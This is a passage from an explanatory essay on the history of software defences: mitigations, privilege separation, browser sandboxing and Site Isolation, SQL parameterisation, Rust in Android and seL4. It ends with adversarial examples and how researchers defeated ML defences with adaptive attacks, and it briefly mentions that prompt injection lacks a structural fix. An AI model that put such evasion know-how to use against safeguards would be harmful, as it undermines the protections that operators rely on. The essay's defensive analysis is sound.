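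Low overhead wasn't enough to get a defence adopted, as the software shadow stack shows. Szekeres and colleagues found that compatibility mattered nearly as much as overhead. Vendors wanted defences that needed no changes to source code, worked with old libraries and never crashed a program that was working correctly. Canaries met all three conditions. Control-flow integrity with short lists of permitted targets worked poorly with separately compiled libraries, and complete memory safety could raise false alarms when a protected program exchanged pointers with an unprotected one.

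Special hardware can reduce the overhead of these mitigations, as it did for non-executable memory and later for shadow stacks. Apple has since done the same for memory checks with Memory Integrity Enforcement.

### When assumptions change

Jacobs and colleagues call a defence fragile if it fails when its assumptions about attackers, surroundings or neighbouring software stop holding. They tested for this with a map of memory-corruption attacks. Each point is something an attacker can do or know, such as "read a pointer to code", and each link is an action that leads from one point to another. Defences could block more than 50 of these links. For each of 40 defences, the researchers marked the links it blocks and those it assumes something else has blocked. They then used a program to check whether an attacker could still reach a goal.

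To save time, some memory-safety schemes checked only writes, on the theory that an attacker has to write to corrupt anything. This failed because a bad read can load the wrong pointer into the program, which then follows it. The map reproduced all four bypasses that the researchers had catalogued for one such scheme.

Another bypass became possible when developers rewrote part of a C program in Rust. The C code had control-flow integrity and the Rust code was memory-safe, so each part had its own protection. But if a bug in the C code overwrites a pointer that the Rust code later follows, neither protection catches it. Rust does not check the pointer because it assumes all pointers are valid, and the control-flow checks cover only the C code. Researchers found 55 minimal combinations of memory-safety defences that protect C code on its own. Only four remained secure alongside Rust, and all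 four prevent invalid pointers from arising. The others catch an invalid pointer only when the C code uses it, which is too late if the Rust code uses it first.

Graphics processors, the main hardware for machine learning, are a third case. Many lack non-executable memory and let programs overwrite their own code. Every defence against control-flow hijacking on the map depended on non-executable memory and read-only code, since an attacker who can rewrite the code does not need to corrupt a pointer. The lack of these protections did not affect defences that enforce memory safety.

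Defences that acted early in an attack were generally more robust than those that acted late. However, the method treats each link as either open or blocked, so it misses defences that block a link imperfectly. It also assumes that the attacker has the source code and can run the program any number of times. A route on the map shows that an attack is possible, but not how much work it would take.

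### Exploitation after the bypasses

In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues reported that real exploits had defeated every protection then in wide use. Those protections may still have helped, because a bypass shows only that someone can get through, perhaps with months of work and a second bug. Whether a mitigation helped depends on how many attackers still succeed and whom they have the resources to attack.

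Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* counted the remote code execution flaws in the company's products that attackers were known to have exploited. The number fell from 70 in 2010 to 20 in 2013. Microsoft attributed much of the decline to mitigations, mainly randomisation and non-executable memory, but customers were also installing fixes faster. Most of the decline was in flaws first exploited after a fix was available, which fell from 53 to 7. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before a fix exists, fell only from 17 to 13. Faster patching would produce that pattern, but so would mitigations if they made it slower to turn a published fix into a working exploit, and the counts alone can't separate the two.

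According to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, Miller showed in a February 2019 talk in Israel that the number of exploited flaws had fallen steadily since 2010, while the number Microsoft fixed each year had grown. BornCity's *Microsoft analysis* (2019), citing the slides, reports that attackers had recently exploited only 2 to 3 percent of fixed flaws within 30 days of the fix.

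That share also falls when Microsoft fixes more bugs, even if attackers are as active as before, so the number of exploited flaws matters too. In July 2026, CrowdStrike counted 622 fixes in Microsoft's monthly update, roughly triple the number in June, and two of those flaws were already under attack. Between 2010 and 2019, however, the number of exploited flaws also fell.

Miller's comparison of Windows versions comes closer to isolating the effect of mitigations. Only about 40 percent of the Windows zero-day exploits that attackers used between 2015 and 2019 worked on the newest version, according to Petri's *Research Shows Zero-Days Much Less Likely to Compromise Latest Windows OS Version*. The article attributes "about 66%" to mitigations, which must mean 66 percent of the failures, since only about 60 percent of the exploits failed. Newer mitigations would then have stopped roughly two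 in five of all the exploits. The attackers may have written some of them for older versions and could perhaps have adapted them, so the figure is better evidence of added work for attackers than of permanent protection.

The victims also changed. According to MacSurfer's report of the 2019 talk, 90 percent of the 2018 zero-days in Microsoft products were used in targeted attacks, and mass exploitation had become uncommon. Ordinary users benefited greatly, but harm fell less than exploitation did because, according to PortSwigger, criminals turned to phishing, fake technical support and documents that trick people into running malicious macros.

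Prices also suggest that exploits became more expensive to produce, though the evidence is thinner. Microsoft's analysis of the 2010 to 2013 figures states that exploits had become more expensive to develop and that undisclosed ones had gained value on the underground market, but it gives no prices. Richer buyers could also explain higher prices, but if demand were the only cause, the number of exploits in use should have risen, and the known number fell. That combination fits better with higher production costs. The known number may be misleading, though, because nobody can count exploits that were never detected, and the buyers who pay the most have good reason to use them quietly. Higher prices also hurt defenders by encouraging researchers who find a flaw to sell it in secret instead of reporting it.

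Miller described the overall change in a second 2019 talk, *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape*, as a move from easy stack overruns to "complex-and-expensive chains of multiple exploits". Bugs kept appearing, and memory-safety errors still caused about 70 percent of the flaws Microsoft fixed. Miller wanted developers to move towards languages such as Rust and C#. Ben Hawkes, who led Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, argued in response to the February talk that progress in browser mitigations had "stalled" and that exploit developers were ahead for the time being. Hawkes thought the best investments against attacks that corrupt only data were stronger sandboxes and isolating websites from one another inside the browser.

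## Containment in operating systems and browsers, 2003 to 2019

The designers of the sandboxes Hawkes wanted to strengthen assumed that some attackers would take over a program despite its mitigations. Anderson had made the same assumption in 1972, but his reference monitor needed a specially built operating system. By the early 2000s, developers were applying the idea to ordinary programs by splitting them into several processes, each with its own area of memory that the operating system protects from other processes.

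### Splitting a login server

OpenSSH is software for logging in to a computer over a network. Its server needs superuser rights, which give complete control of the machine, to check passwords and start sessions under users' accounts. It used to keep those rights throughout every connection, so an exploitable bug almost anywhere in its code could give an attacker control of the machine.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server into two processes. One is unprivileged and handles all the network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty directory instead of the computer's files. The other, the monitor, keeps the superuser rights and carries out the few operations that need them. For example, the server proves its identity by signing data with a private key. The unprivileged process sends the data to the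 monitor and gets back a signature, but it has no access to the key. The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed. It accepts some requests only once and others only after an earlier step, and it ends the connection if it receives anything else. After a successful login, a new process takes over with only that user's rights.

Including the libraries the server used, 67.7 percent of the code now ran without special rights and 32.3 percent ran with them. If bugs occur evenly throughout the code, about two thirds of them would no longer give an attacker those rights. Provos and colleagues called this a rough estimate, but they also checked five known flaws and found that the split would have contained all of them. Three had let a stranger take over the machine without logging in. One of these was in the code for processing network packets, and another was in one of the login methods.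 The third was in zlib, a compression library from another project, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. The other two flaws had let a logged-in user become superuser. Some of the five came to light only after the team had written the new code, which makes the result more convincing than a purely retrospective test.

The split required changing about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000 new ones. Logging in took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, a difference within measurement error. OpenSSH later made the separation mandatory.

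The protection still depended on the kernel and on the monitor handling malformed requests correctly. An attacker who took over the unprivileged process could also open network connections from the machine, and other computers might trust those connections because they came from that machine.

### Less privilege or less trusted code

Daniel Bernstein wrote the mail server qmail in the 1990s and in 1997 offered $500 to anyone who found a security hole in it. Nobody had found one by 2007, when he doubled the offer. Yet in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong".

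He objected that a restricted program can still do harm with the access it needs for its job. Researchers had confined the part of the Netscape browser that looked up websites' network addresses, so that it could not read the user's disk. An attacker who exploited a bug in it could still supply false addresses and divert the user's connections, so developers had to fix the bug just as urgently as before.

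Bernstein wanted to reduce the amount of trusted code instead. He called code untrusted if it cannot violate the user's security requirements however badly it behaves. His example was a converter that can only read one JPEG file and write one plain bitmap. An attacker who takes it over can choose the resulting picture, but whoever supplied the file could already do that, so bugs in the converter do not matter for security. The address-lookup program is harder to make untrusted because it handles data from many sources and has to protect each from the others.

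By this standard, qmail failed too. Bernstein had divided its programs among several accounts and written in its documentation that an intruder who controlled five of them still couldn't take over the machine. But a bug in the program that sent mail would have let an intruder steal or alter everybody's outgoing messages. He concluded that qmail owed its security record to having very few bugs, and that the division had contributed nothing.

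The objection gives too little weight to the damage a sandbox prevents, though it is right about what a sandbox proves. *Qmail retrospective* (2025) points out that crashing an online shop is very different from stealing its customers' card details. Bernstein accepted that minimising privilege might reduce the damage from some security holes. His distinction is most useful for separating sandboxes that make a bug harmless from those that only make it less serious. OpenSSH came fairly close to the first kind against attackers who had not logged in, because each connection had its own unprivileged process. Browsers were much further from it, and Bernstein noted that the operating system did nothing to stop one web page from stealing another's data inside the same browser.

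### Chromium's two parts

Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) said that perfect code was almost impossible in a project of the browser's size. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis therefore assumed an attacker who knew of an unpatched flaw and could get the user to open a malicious page. They wanted to stop this attacker from installing malware, recording keystrokes in other programs or reading the user's files.

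The design divided the browser into a rendering engine and a browser kernel. The sandboxed rendering engine interpreted web pages, decoded images and ran scripts. The browser kernel, which was separate from the operating system's kernel, managed files, saved passwords and network connections. When a user uploaded a photo, the browser kernel displayed the window for choosing a file and then gave the rendering engine access to that file only. Choosing the file granted permission, so the user didn't have to answer a separate security question.

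To estimate how much this would help, Barth and colleagues took 129 vulnerabilities that Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple had patched in their browsers between July 2007 and July 2008, and worked out where each would have been in Chromium. They placed 87, or 67.4 percent, in the rendering engine. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38, or 70.4 percent, would have been in the rendering engine and 11 in the browser kernel, while the remaining five did not fit either part. Eight of those 11 came from passing input to the operating system without checking it. More sandboxing would have done little about these eight, because some part of the browser has to pass input to the operating system.

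These figures count published entries, and a single Firefox entry could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs. They also show where flaws would have been, not whether the sandbox would have contained an attack. Still, they suggest that the designers had put the riskier code inside the sandbox. The rendering engine had about 59 percent of Chromium's code but would have had 73 percent of the flaws that Barth and colleagues could assign to a component.

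A bug that the developers found before the first release showed what the sandbox could and couldn't do. An attacker could make a library in the rendering engine request files from the user's disk or pages from other websites. The browser kernel blocked the requests for files but allowed the requests for web pages, because ordinary sites constantly load material from one another and blocking those requests would have broken the sites.

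Compatibility also explains the largest gap in the design. Only the rendering engine kept websites apart, so an attacker who took it over could act as any website and read every password saved in the browser. Plug-ins such as Adobe Flash ran outside the sandbox with all of the user's rights because existing plug-ins expected that access.

### Chained flaws and the arithmetic of layers

Attackers responded by combining flaws. At Pwnium, a contest Google held in 2012, two entrants escaped Chrome's sandbox and each won $60,000. Chromium's *A Tale Of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012) reports that a researcher known as Pinkie Pie used six bugs, and that Google blocked both exploits within 24 hours of seeing them. The other winner, Sergey Glazunov, used about 14, according to Softpedia's *The sophisticated attack relied on a number of bugs and poor implementations* (2012). His exploit involved no memory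 corruption, as Chromium's *A Tale Of Two Pwnies (Part 2)* (2012) explains, so canaries and address randomisation could not stop it.

Needing several flaws can make an attack much less likely. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in the rendering engine and a 5 percent chance of finding a way out of the sandbox. (These percentages are invented, and real ones are very hard to estimate.) If the two events are independent, the chance of having both is

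0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent

In general, though, the second number has to be the chance that an attacker who has already found the first flaw also finds an escape. That chance can be far above 5 percent. Suppose that out of 100 attackers, ten find a flaw in the rendering engine and five find an escape. If the five are all among the ten, because the same experts are good at both, then 5 percent of attackers can complete the chain. That is ten times the 0.5 percent that multiplication gives, although neither layer has become weaker.

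A component shared by both layers causes a similar problem. Chromium's rendering engine and browser kernel both parse web addresses, for example, and if they use the same code, one flaw could affect both sides of the boundary. Suppose the attacker has a 2 percent chance of finding a shared flaw that defeats both layers at once, and otherwise needs the two independent flaws. The total chance is then

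0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0249, or about 2.5 percent

Making each separate layer ten times harder to break would reduce the total risk only to about 2.0 percent, because nearly all of what remains comes from the shared component. Adding layers helps most when they depend on different code and require different skills to break.

### Spectre and Site Isolation

In January 2018, researchers published a serious weakness in processors, which every process on a computer relies on. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. It discards the results of wrong guesses, but the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can detect these traces by timing its memory reads. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) demonstrated a script that used this effect to read data from the browser process running it.

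Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine, found in *Spectre is here to stay* that untrusted code could use Spectre attacks to read all the memory in its own process. The attacks needed no browser bug, and they worked even though JavaScript, the language of web scripts, is memory-safe. The researchers concluded that, on the hardware of the time, the Spectre weaknesses "defeat all language-enforced confidentiality". Since pages from different websites often shared a process, a malicious page could potentially read private data from another site.

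Browser makers tried mitigations first, giving scripts less precise clocks and changing their JavaScript compilers to block dangerous guesses by the processor. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains why neither was enough. Attackers could build other clocks or amplify the timing differences until a coarse clock could detect them. The compiler changes missed some forms of the attack and slowed some workloads by up to 15 percent.

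Site Isolation instead limits each process to one website and keeps other sites' data out of it, on the assumption that a page can read everything in its own process. The privileged browser process keeps track of which site each process serves and blocks requests for another site's cookies or passwords, even if an attacker has taken over the process making them. Google had been working on this for years to contain compromised rendering engines, and Spectre made it urgent. In 2018, Google turned it on in Chrome for all sites on desktop computers. Chrome could then remove the compiler changes and restore the precise clocks, recovering some of the speed and features lost to those mitigations.

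Chrome now ran about 50 percent more rendering processes, but each was smaller, so total memory use rose by only 9 to 13 percent. Pages took at most 2.25 percent longer to show their first content. Going back to a previous page slowed more, from 177 to 227 milliseconds at the 25th percentile.

The engineering effort was much greater. The project took five years and involved about 350 contributors, who added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. Searching for a word on a page, for example, had previously required searching only one process, but now the browser had to combine results from several without revealing one site's contents to another.

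Keeping existing websites working also weakened the protection. Pages legitimately load scripts and images from other sites, so Chrome cannot block all files from other sites. It tries to block the types of file most likely to hold private data, but many websites label their files incorrectly. Relying on the labels alone would have blocked 20 percent of responses. Chrome also checks the beginning of each file, which reduces the figure to below 1 percent, and it lets uncertain cases through.

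In the six months before Site Isolation launched, Chrome received nine reports of bugs that let one site access another's data. In the next six months it received two, and Site Isolation contained both. These numbers are small, and researchers may have started looking elsewhere. Reis and colleagues expected attention to move to what Site Isolation didn't protect, and already knew of 14 bugs that exposed images or other media from other sites. Other bugs let attackers make the browser put two sites in one process. PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* reports that Google also had to fix bypasses in several browser features, including payment handling.

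Phones have less memory, so Chrome for Android at first isolated only sites that users log in to, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. The Hacker News (2021) reported that Mozilla began similar work on Firefox in April 2018 and was still rolling it out three years later. Researchers kept finding new Spectre attacks, and *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) cites one that stole login tokens from web applications in Firefox.

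Site Isolation does not protect against processor flaws that leak data from one process to another. Those flaws need fixes in the hardware or the operating system. Bernstein's JPEG converter also depended on the processor not leaking secrets between processes, an assumption he called "debatable" in 2007.

### The Rule of 2

By 2019, Chromium's developers had turned this experience into the Rule of 2, which forbids code written in an unsafe language from handling untrustworthy input with high privilege. Chromium counts input as untrustworthy if it comes from an unverified source or has a complicated format. A process has high privilege if it can do whatever the user can do, even without superuser rights.

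The rule exempts some heavily tested code, and the Chromium project admits that parts of the browser break the rule. The clearest case is the network service on Windows, which is written in C++, handles data from anyone on the internet and does not run in a sandbox by default. The designers left networking outside the sandbox in 2008, partly for speed. The project calls the network service "a large, soft target". Giving each site its own copy would make a takeover far less serious but would multiply the number of processes.

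The rule also prevents developers from releasing some features, because a new sandboxed process can use too much time or memory. On Android, where the overhead of starting a process is especially high, Chromium has decoded GIF images in the memory-safe language Java instead. It also replaced its C++ parser for JSON, a common data format, with one written in Rust, and now lets the Rust parser handle untrusted data in its most privileged process.

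## Removing whole classes of bugs, 2004 to 2025

Fixing bugs one at a time had reduced their number only slowly, even in OpenBSD. A more effective way to eliminate bugs is to change the tools programmers use so that they can no longer make a particular mistake.

### Parameterised queries

Most websites keep their records in a database and retrieve them with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by customer name. An older program joins the visitor's input to its own SQL text and sends the result to the database as one command. Nothing in the command marks which part came from the visitor. If she typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it as part of the command and may return everybody's orders.

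Many programmers tried to filter the input. *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) explained why this often fails. SQL puts quotation marks around text, so a filter might ban them, but then it rejects a customer named O'Brian. The ban also doesn't protect fields that hold numbers, because numbers don't need quotation marks.

With a parameterised query, the programmer writes the command with a placeholder where the name should go, and the database works out the command's structure from that text alone. The visitor's input arrives afterwards and can only fill the placeholder, so the program doesn't have to recognise an attack. If the input contains SQL, the database searches for a customer with that exact text as their name, as OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains. MySQL, a widely used database, introduced this technique in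 2004.

Su and Wassermann also gave the first formal definition of SQL injection. A database reads a command as a tree, in which names and numbers combine into conditions and conditions combine into the whole command. A legitimate input fills one complete branch, while an attack extends beyond a single branch and changes the structure around it. Their program, SQLCHECK, marked where each input began and ended and blocked any query in which an input didn't fill one complete branch. It correctly classified every attack and every legitimate input in their tests, taking about three milliseconds per query.

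A placeholder in a parameterised query can't stand for a table name or a sort order, so OWASP advises programmers to select these from a fixed list. Parameterised queries also don't stop a visitor from entering an ordinary value that belongs to someone else's record. Preventing that takes access controls, and OWASP still recommends least privilege for every database account.

### Memory-safe languages

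In C and C++, the programmer must track how large each piece of memory is and whether the program has already released it. Rust handles both. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program releases the memory when it has finished with the owner. The compiler checks every reference to the data and rejects the program if a reference could outlast it, which rules out use-after-free bugs. Sizes are often unknown until the program runs, so Rust checks them then. If an image parser tries to write a 101st number into a space for 100, it stops before it overwrites anything.

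Java also prevents these errors, but it needs a separate system to manage memory while the program runs, so it is unsuitable for the lowest layers of an operating system. Google (2021) adopted Rust for those layers of Android because Rust offers the same protection at about the speed of C and C++. Adding memory safety to existing C programs, by contrast, had slowed them heavily.

The Rust compiler can't check everything an operating system does, such as controlling hardware or calling code written in C. Programmers put these operations in blocks marked "unsafe". Most of Rust's checks still apply inside them, but a mistake there can corrupt memory anywhere in the program. Programmers usually keep the blocks small and give them an interface that the rest of the program can't misuse, so reviewers have only a few lines to examine. Android's software for ultra-wideband radio needed just two unsafe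 blocks (Google, 2022).

About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). One of these blocks nearly caused Android's first memory-safety vulnerability in Rust, an overrun in the image decoder CrabbyAVIF, but developers fixed it before public release. Even if they had missed it, a mitigation would have made it unexploitable on many phones. Android's default memory allocator, which some manufacturers replace, surrounds large blocks of memory with pages that crash the program when it touches them.

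### Android's record

Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. The table shows how the share of Android vulnerabilities caused by memory-safety bugs changed.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety share | 76% | over 70% | over 70% | 36% | 24–36% | 24% | under 20% |

The entries for 2020 and 2021 come from the description of Vander Stoep's chart, which places both years above the industry's usual 70 percent. The range for 2023 follows from Google's (2024) statement that the share kept falling that year.

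The number of memory-safety flaws fell along with their share, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall just because people reported more flaws of other kinds. The number rose slightly in 2023, but Google projected 36 for 2024, based on 27 by September. Memory-safety flaws were also disproportionately severe, making up 36 percent of the vulnerabilities in Android's security bulletins in 2022 but 86 percent of the critical ones.

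Google was also improving its testing and mitigations during these years, so the new languages may not explain the whole change. Google argued that other projects had adopted the same tools without a comparable change, but it gave no figures for those projects.

The difference in flaw density is much larger. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability, the CrabbyAVIF bug, in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The comparison favours Rust somewhat, because people have had longer to find bugs in the older code, and an estimate based on one bug is very uncertain. But if the Rust code contained ten more such bugs, its density would still be about 450 times lower.

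The same figures allow a rough comparison of the unsafe blocks with C and C++. If the 200,000 or so unsafe lines were as likely to contain flaws as C or C++ code, they would have produced about 200 vulnerabilities, but developers have found one.

### Why old code can stay

Google says rewriting Android's tens of millions of lines of C and C++ was never feasible. Most of that code remains. The number of flaws still fell because people gradually find and fix the bugs in code that developers maintain but no longer change much. In 2021, about half of Android's memory bugs were less than a year old.

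Google models this as exponential decay. If bugs last *L* years on average before someone finds them, the density of bugs in code that is *t* years old, compared with new code, is

e<sup>−*t*/*L*</sup>

In Android and Chromium, the bug lifetime *L* is about 2.5 years, so new code has about 7.4 times as many bugs per line as five-year-old code. The ratio is 3.4 with the longer lifetimes that another research group measured in open-source software. Writing a thousand lines of new code in Rust therefore prevents far more bugs than rewriting a thousand lines of old code in Rust removes.

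Suppose a C++ program has 900 memory bugs. Each year developers find and fix a third of them, roughly what an average bug lifetime of 2.5 years implies, and new code adds 300, so the total stays at 900. Now suppose the developers keep the old code in C++ but switch to a memory-safe language for new code, either all at once or in equal steps over five years. For simplicity, assume the safe code adds no memory bugs.

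| Year | New code stays in C++ | All new code safe at once | New code safe in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 1 | 900 | 600 | 840 |
| 2 | 900 | 400 | 740 |
| 3 | 900 | 267 | 613 |
| 4 | 900 | 178 | 469 |
| 5 | 900 | 119 | 313 |

In the gradual version, the program ends with more C++ than it started with but about a third as many memory bugs. Google's own simulation, which assumed a ten-year transition and a codebase that doubled every six years, produced the same pattern.

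The speed of the decline depends on how hard people look for old bugs. If OpenBSD's foundational vulnerabilities had an average lifetime of 2.5 years, only 5 percent should have remained after seven and a half years, but Ozment and Schechter used a model to estimate that about a third did. Measured lifetimes also leave out bugs nobody has found yet, so they probably make old code look safer than it is.

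Android still has memory-safety bugs. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) reports that the December 2026 release fixed 85 flaws, including one that could let the decoder for MPEG-2, a video format from the 1990s, write outside its memory. Arghire's *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the November update fixed more than 200. That is more than Google's figures imply for all of 2024, though neither count separates out memory-safety flaws.

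### The seL4 proof

A memory-safe language prevents one class of bug in every program written in it. Formal verification can rule out every departure from a specification, but each program needs its own proof. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the machine. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

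In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel does only what its specification allows. A computer checked every step. Even the Orange Book's top rating had required a proof only of a system's design. *What the Proof Implies* points out that seL4's proof also rules out whole classes of common programming errors. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash or overrun its memory.

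Klein, Andronick and colleagues assumed in *seL4* that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that later work removed the assumption about the compiler for two types of processor by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. The team also proved that the kernel prevents programs from altering or learning data without permission.

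The proofs make other assumptions too. Some devices can write to memory directly, so the software that controls them needs its own verification or a verified component to check its requests. The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in its model of the hardware, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that the model is incomplete. Spectre exploited a channel missing from the model, the timing of the processor's cache. The specification can also be wrong, since a proof establishes "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", as Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* puts it.

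According to Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, the original seL4 proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C, and took about 11 person-years of work specific to seL4. At the same rate, verifying 10 million lines would take more than 12,000 person-years, and larger programs are usually harder to verify per line because their parts interact more. Such verification therefore suits a small trusted component that confines everything else, much as Anderson wanted in 1972.

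### The case for mitigating existing code

Úlfar Erlingsson, who helped invent control-flow integrity, is more concerned with the C and C++ already in use, especially on servers. In *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (2025), he argues that rewriting the most important parts in safe languages will take a decade or more. Meanwhile, he wants software makers to combine four mitigations that some large products already use. These would not stop memory corruption, but he expects them to stop most attackers from turning it into full control of a program.

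Stack integrity takes any variable that a pointer can reach and moves it off the stack, away from the return addresses. Control-flow integrity restricts each call through a pointer to functions of a matching type. Heap integrity divides the heap, the area for data that outlives a single function call, into many regions by type. A stray write is then likely to hit only similar data. Pointer integrity scrambles each pointer with a secret, which makes it very hard for an attacker to forge one that works.

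All four protections are attractive because they are easy to adopt. According to Erlingsson, compilers can add them to unmodified programs with little loss of speed and no special hardware. A small number of compiler developers could then protect most existing software, although they would first have to make the protections compatible with each other and easy to switch on.

Erlingsson's main evidence is that attacks giving full control of Apple's devices have become rarer and more expensive since Apple began deploying such defences in 2019. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because Apple's pointer protection relies on special processor features and Apple made other security improvements over the same period. Erlingsson did not test all four protections together in software alone. He also acknowledges that they may fail for programs such as JavaScript engines, which execute instructions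 they receive as data. An attacker who corrupts those instructions may gain control without breaking any of the protections.

Google's approach and Erlingsson's complement each other fairly well. Memory-safe languages keep bugs out of new code, and mitigations protect old code while developers are still finding its bugs. Fewer bugs also make mitigations and sandboxes more effective, because an attacker who needs several flaws has fewer to choose from.

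### What elimination required

Elimination worked where developers had a precise definition of the bug, a construction that excluded it, and a migration they could afford.

Writing outside the reserved memory is an error in any program, but most of Android's remaining flaws cannot be defined so generally. Google found that the flaws in its Java code were largely logic bugs, such as a check that gives an app a permission it should not have. Whether the app should have it depends on what the designers intended, so a compiler cannot detect the mistake unless that intent is specified.

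Defining a class of bugs is of limited use without a practical way to rule it out. Programmers understood memory corruption long before Rust, and Java already prevented it, but operating-system developers had no widely used language that combined safety with low-level control. Prompt injection still has no equivalent of the parameterised query, and David C doubts anyone will find one for current language models.

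Migration was practical for Android partly because the old code could stay. Rust also seems to have saved work. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, made by overlapping groups of developers, and found that the Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review. Developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Teams may have used Rust for easier tasks, but there is no sign in these results that it slowed them down.

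An easy fix can take decades to spread if programmers are free to ignore it. Twenty years after MySQL introduced parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI were still warning companies about the flaw. Their *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) came after a campaign in which attackers used it in a file-transfer product to reach thousands of organisations. Programmers had kept building queries by joining text together because that still worked. The agencies recommended libraries that make the safe method the default, and automatic checks that catch the unsafe one when a programmer submits code.

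## Hardening machine-learning models against attack, 2013 to 2026

Programmers can forbid unsafe database queries because they can say exactly what makes a query unsafe. An image classifier has no comparable rule to check, because it learns to recognise a school bus from labelled photographs and no line of its code describes one. In 2013, separate teams led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy showed that an attacker could make a trained model give a wrong answer by making very small changes to its input. When Szegedy's team altered a photograph of a school bus too slightly for a person to notice, the network labelled it an ostrich.

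Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Over the following years they published many ways of hardening classifiers, but most failed once someone who knew how they worked attacked them. Developers of language models later ran into the same problem.

### Training against the worst case

The most direct remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. A fixed collection of examples teaches the model to withstand that collection and little else. A more effective version searches for new examples throughout training. It looks for the model settings *θ* that achieve

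min<sub>*θ*</sub> average<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *δ* the attacker's change and *L* the size of the model's error. The inner part finds the most damaging change no larger than *ε*, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce the error it causes. The search must be repeated whenever the model changes, so this kind of training takes a lot of computation.

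In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues write that only this version of adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. A classifier that withstands small colour changes may still fail on a rotated picture.

Many other defences needed less computation and seemed to work just as well. Attackers usually search for adversarial examples using the model's gradient, which measures how much the error would change if each pixel changed slightly. Some defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding random steps to the computation. Attacks that relied on it failed, although the classifier was still as easy to fool as before. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner called this effect "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences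 from a single conference. The designers of each had claimed, without proof, that it resisted an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks that did not need the exact gradient defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

Like address randomisation, these defences hid something the attacker wanted. Address randomisation hides a random value, but the attackers of 2018 could work out a good substitute for what these defences hid.

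Researchers then accepted that they should test defences with adaptive attacks, but found this hard to do well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that defeated thirteen recent defences, all of whose developers had tried to run adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the paper concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated because each had to be tuned by hand to its defence. The researchers had chosen the thirteen to illustrate a range of approaches, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but it does show that a developer's own adaptive test was weak evidence that a defence worked.

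Combining defences helped less than people hoped. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several combinations, including a group of tampering detectors. The combined systems were not much harder to fool than their individual parts, and attacks designed for one defence often worked on others. As with the layers of a browser's defences, multiplying the failure rates of two classifiers makes sense only if different inputs fool them.

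### A guarantee for very small changes

Certified robustness ended this cycle for one narrow kind of attack, because it comes with a proof. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee for a method called randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A slight change to the picture shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning label comes up with probability *p*, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

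*R* = *σ* × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For *p* = 97.7 percent, it gives 2, so with *σ* = 0.25, *R* is 0.5. The system can only estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee is very likely, but not certain, to hold.

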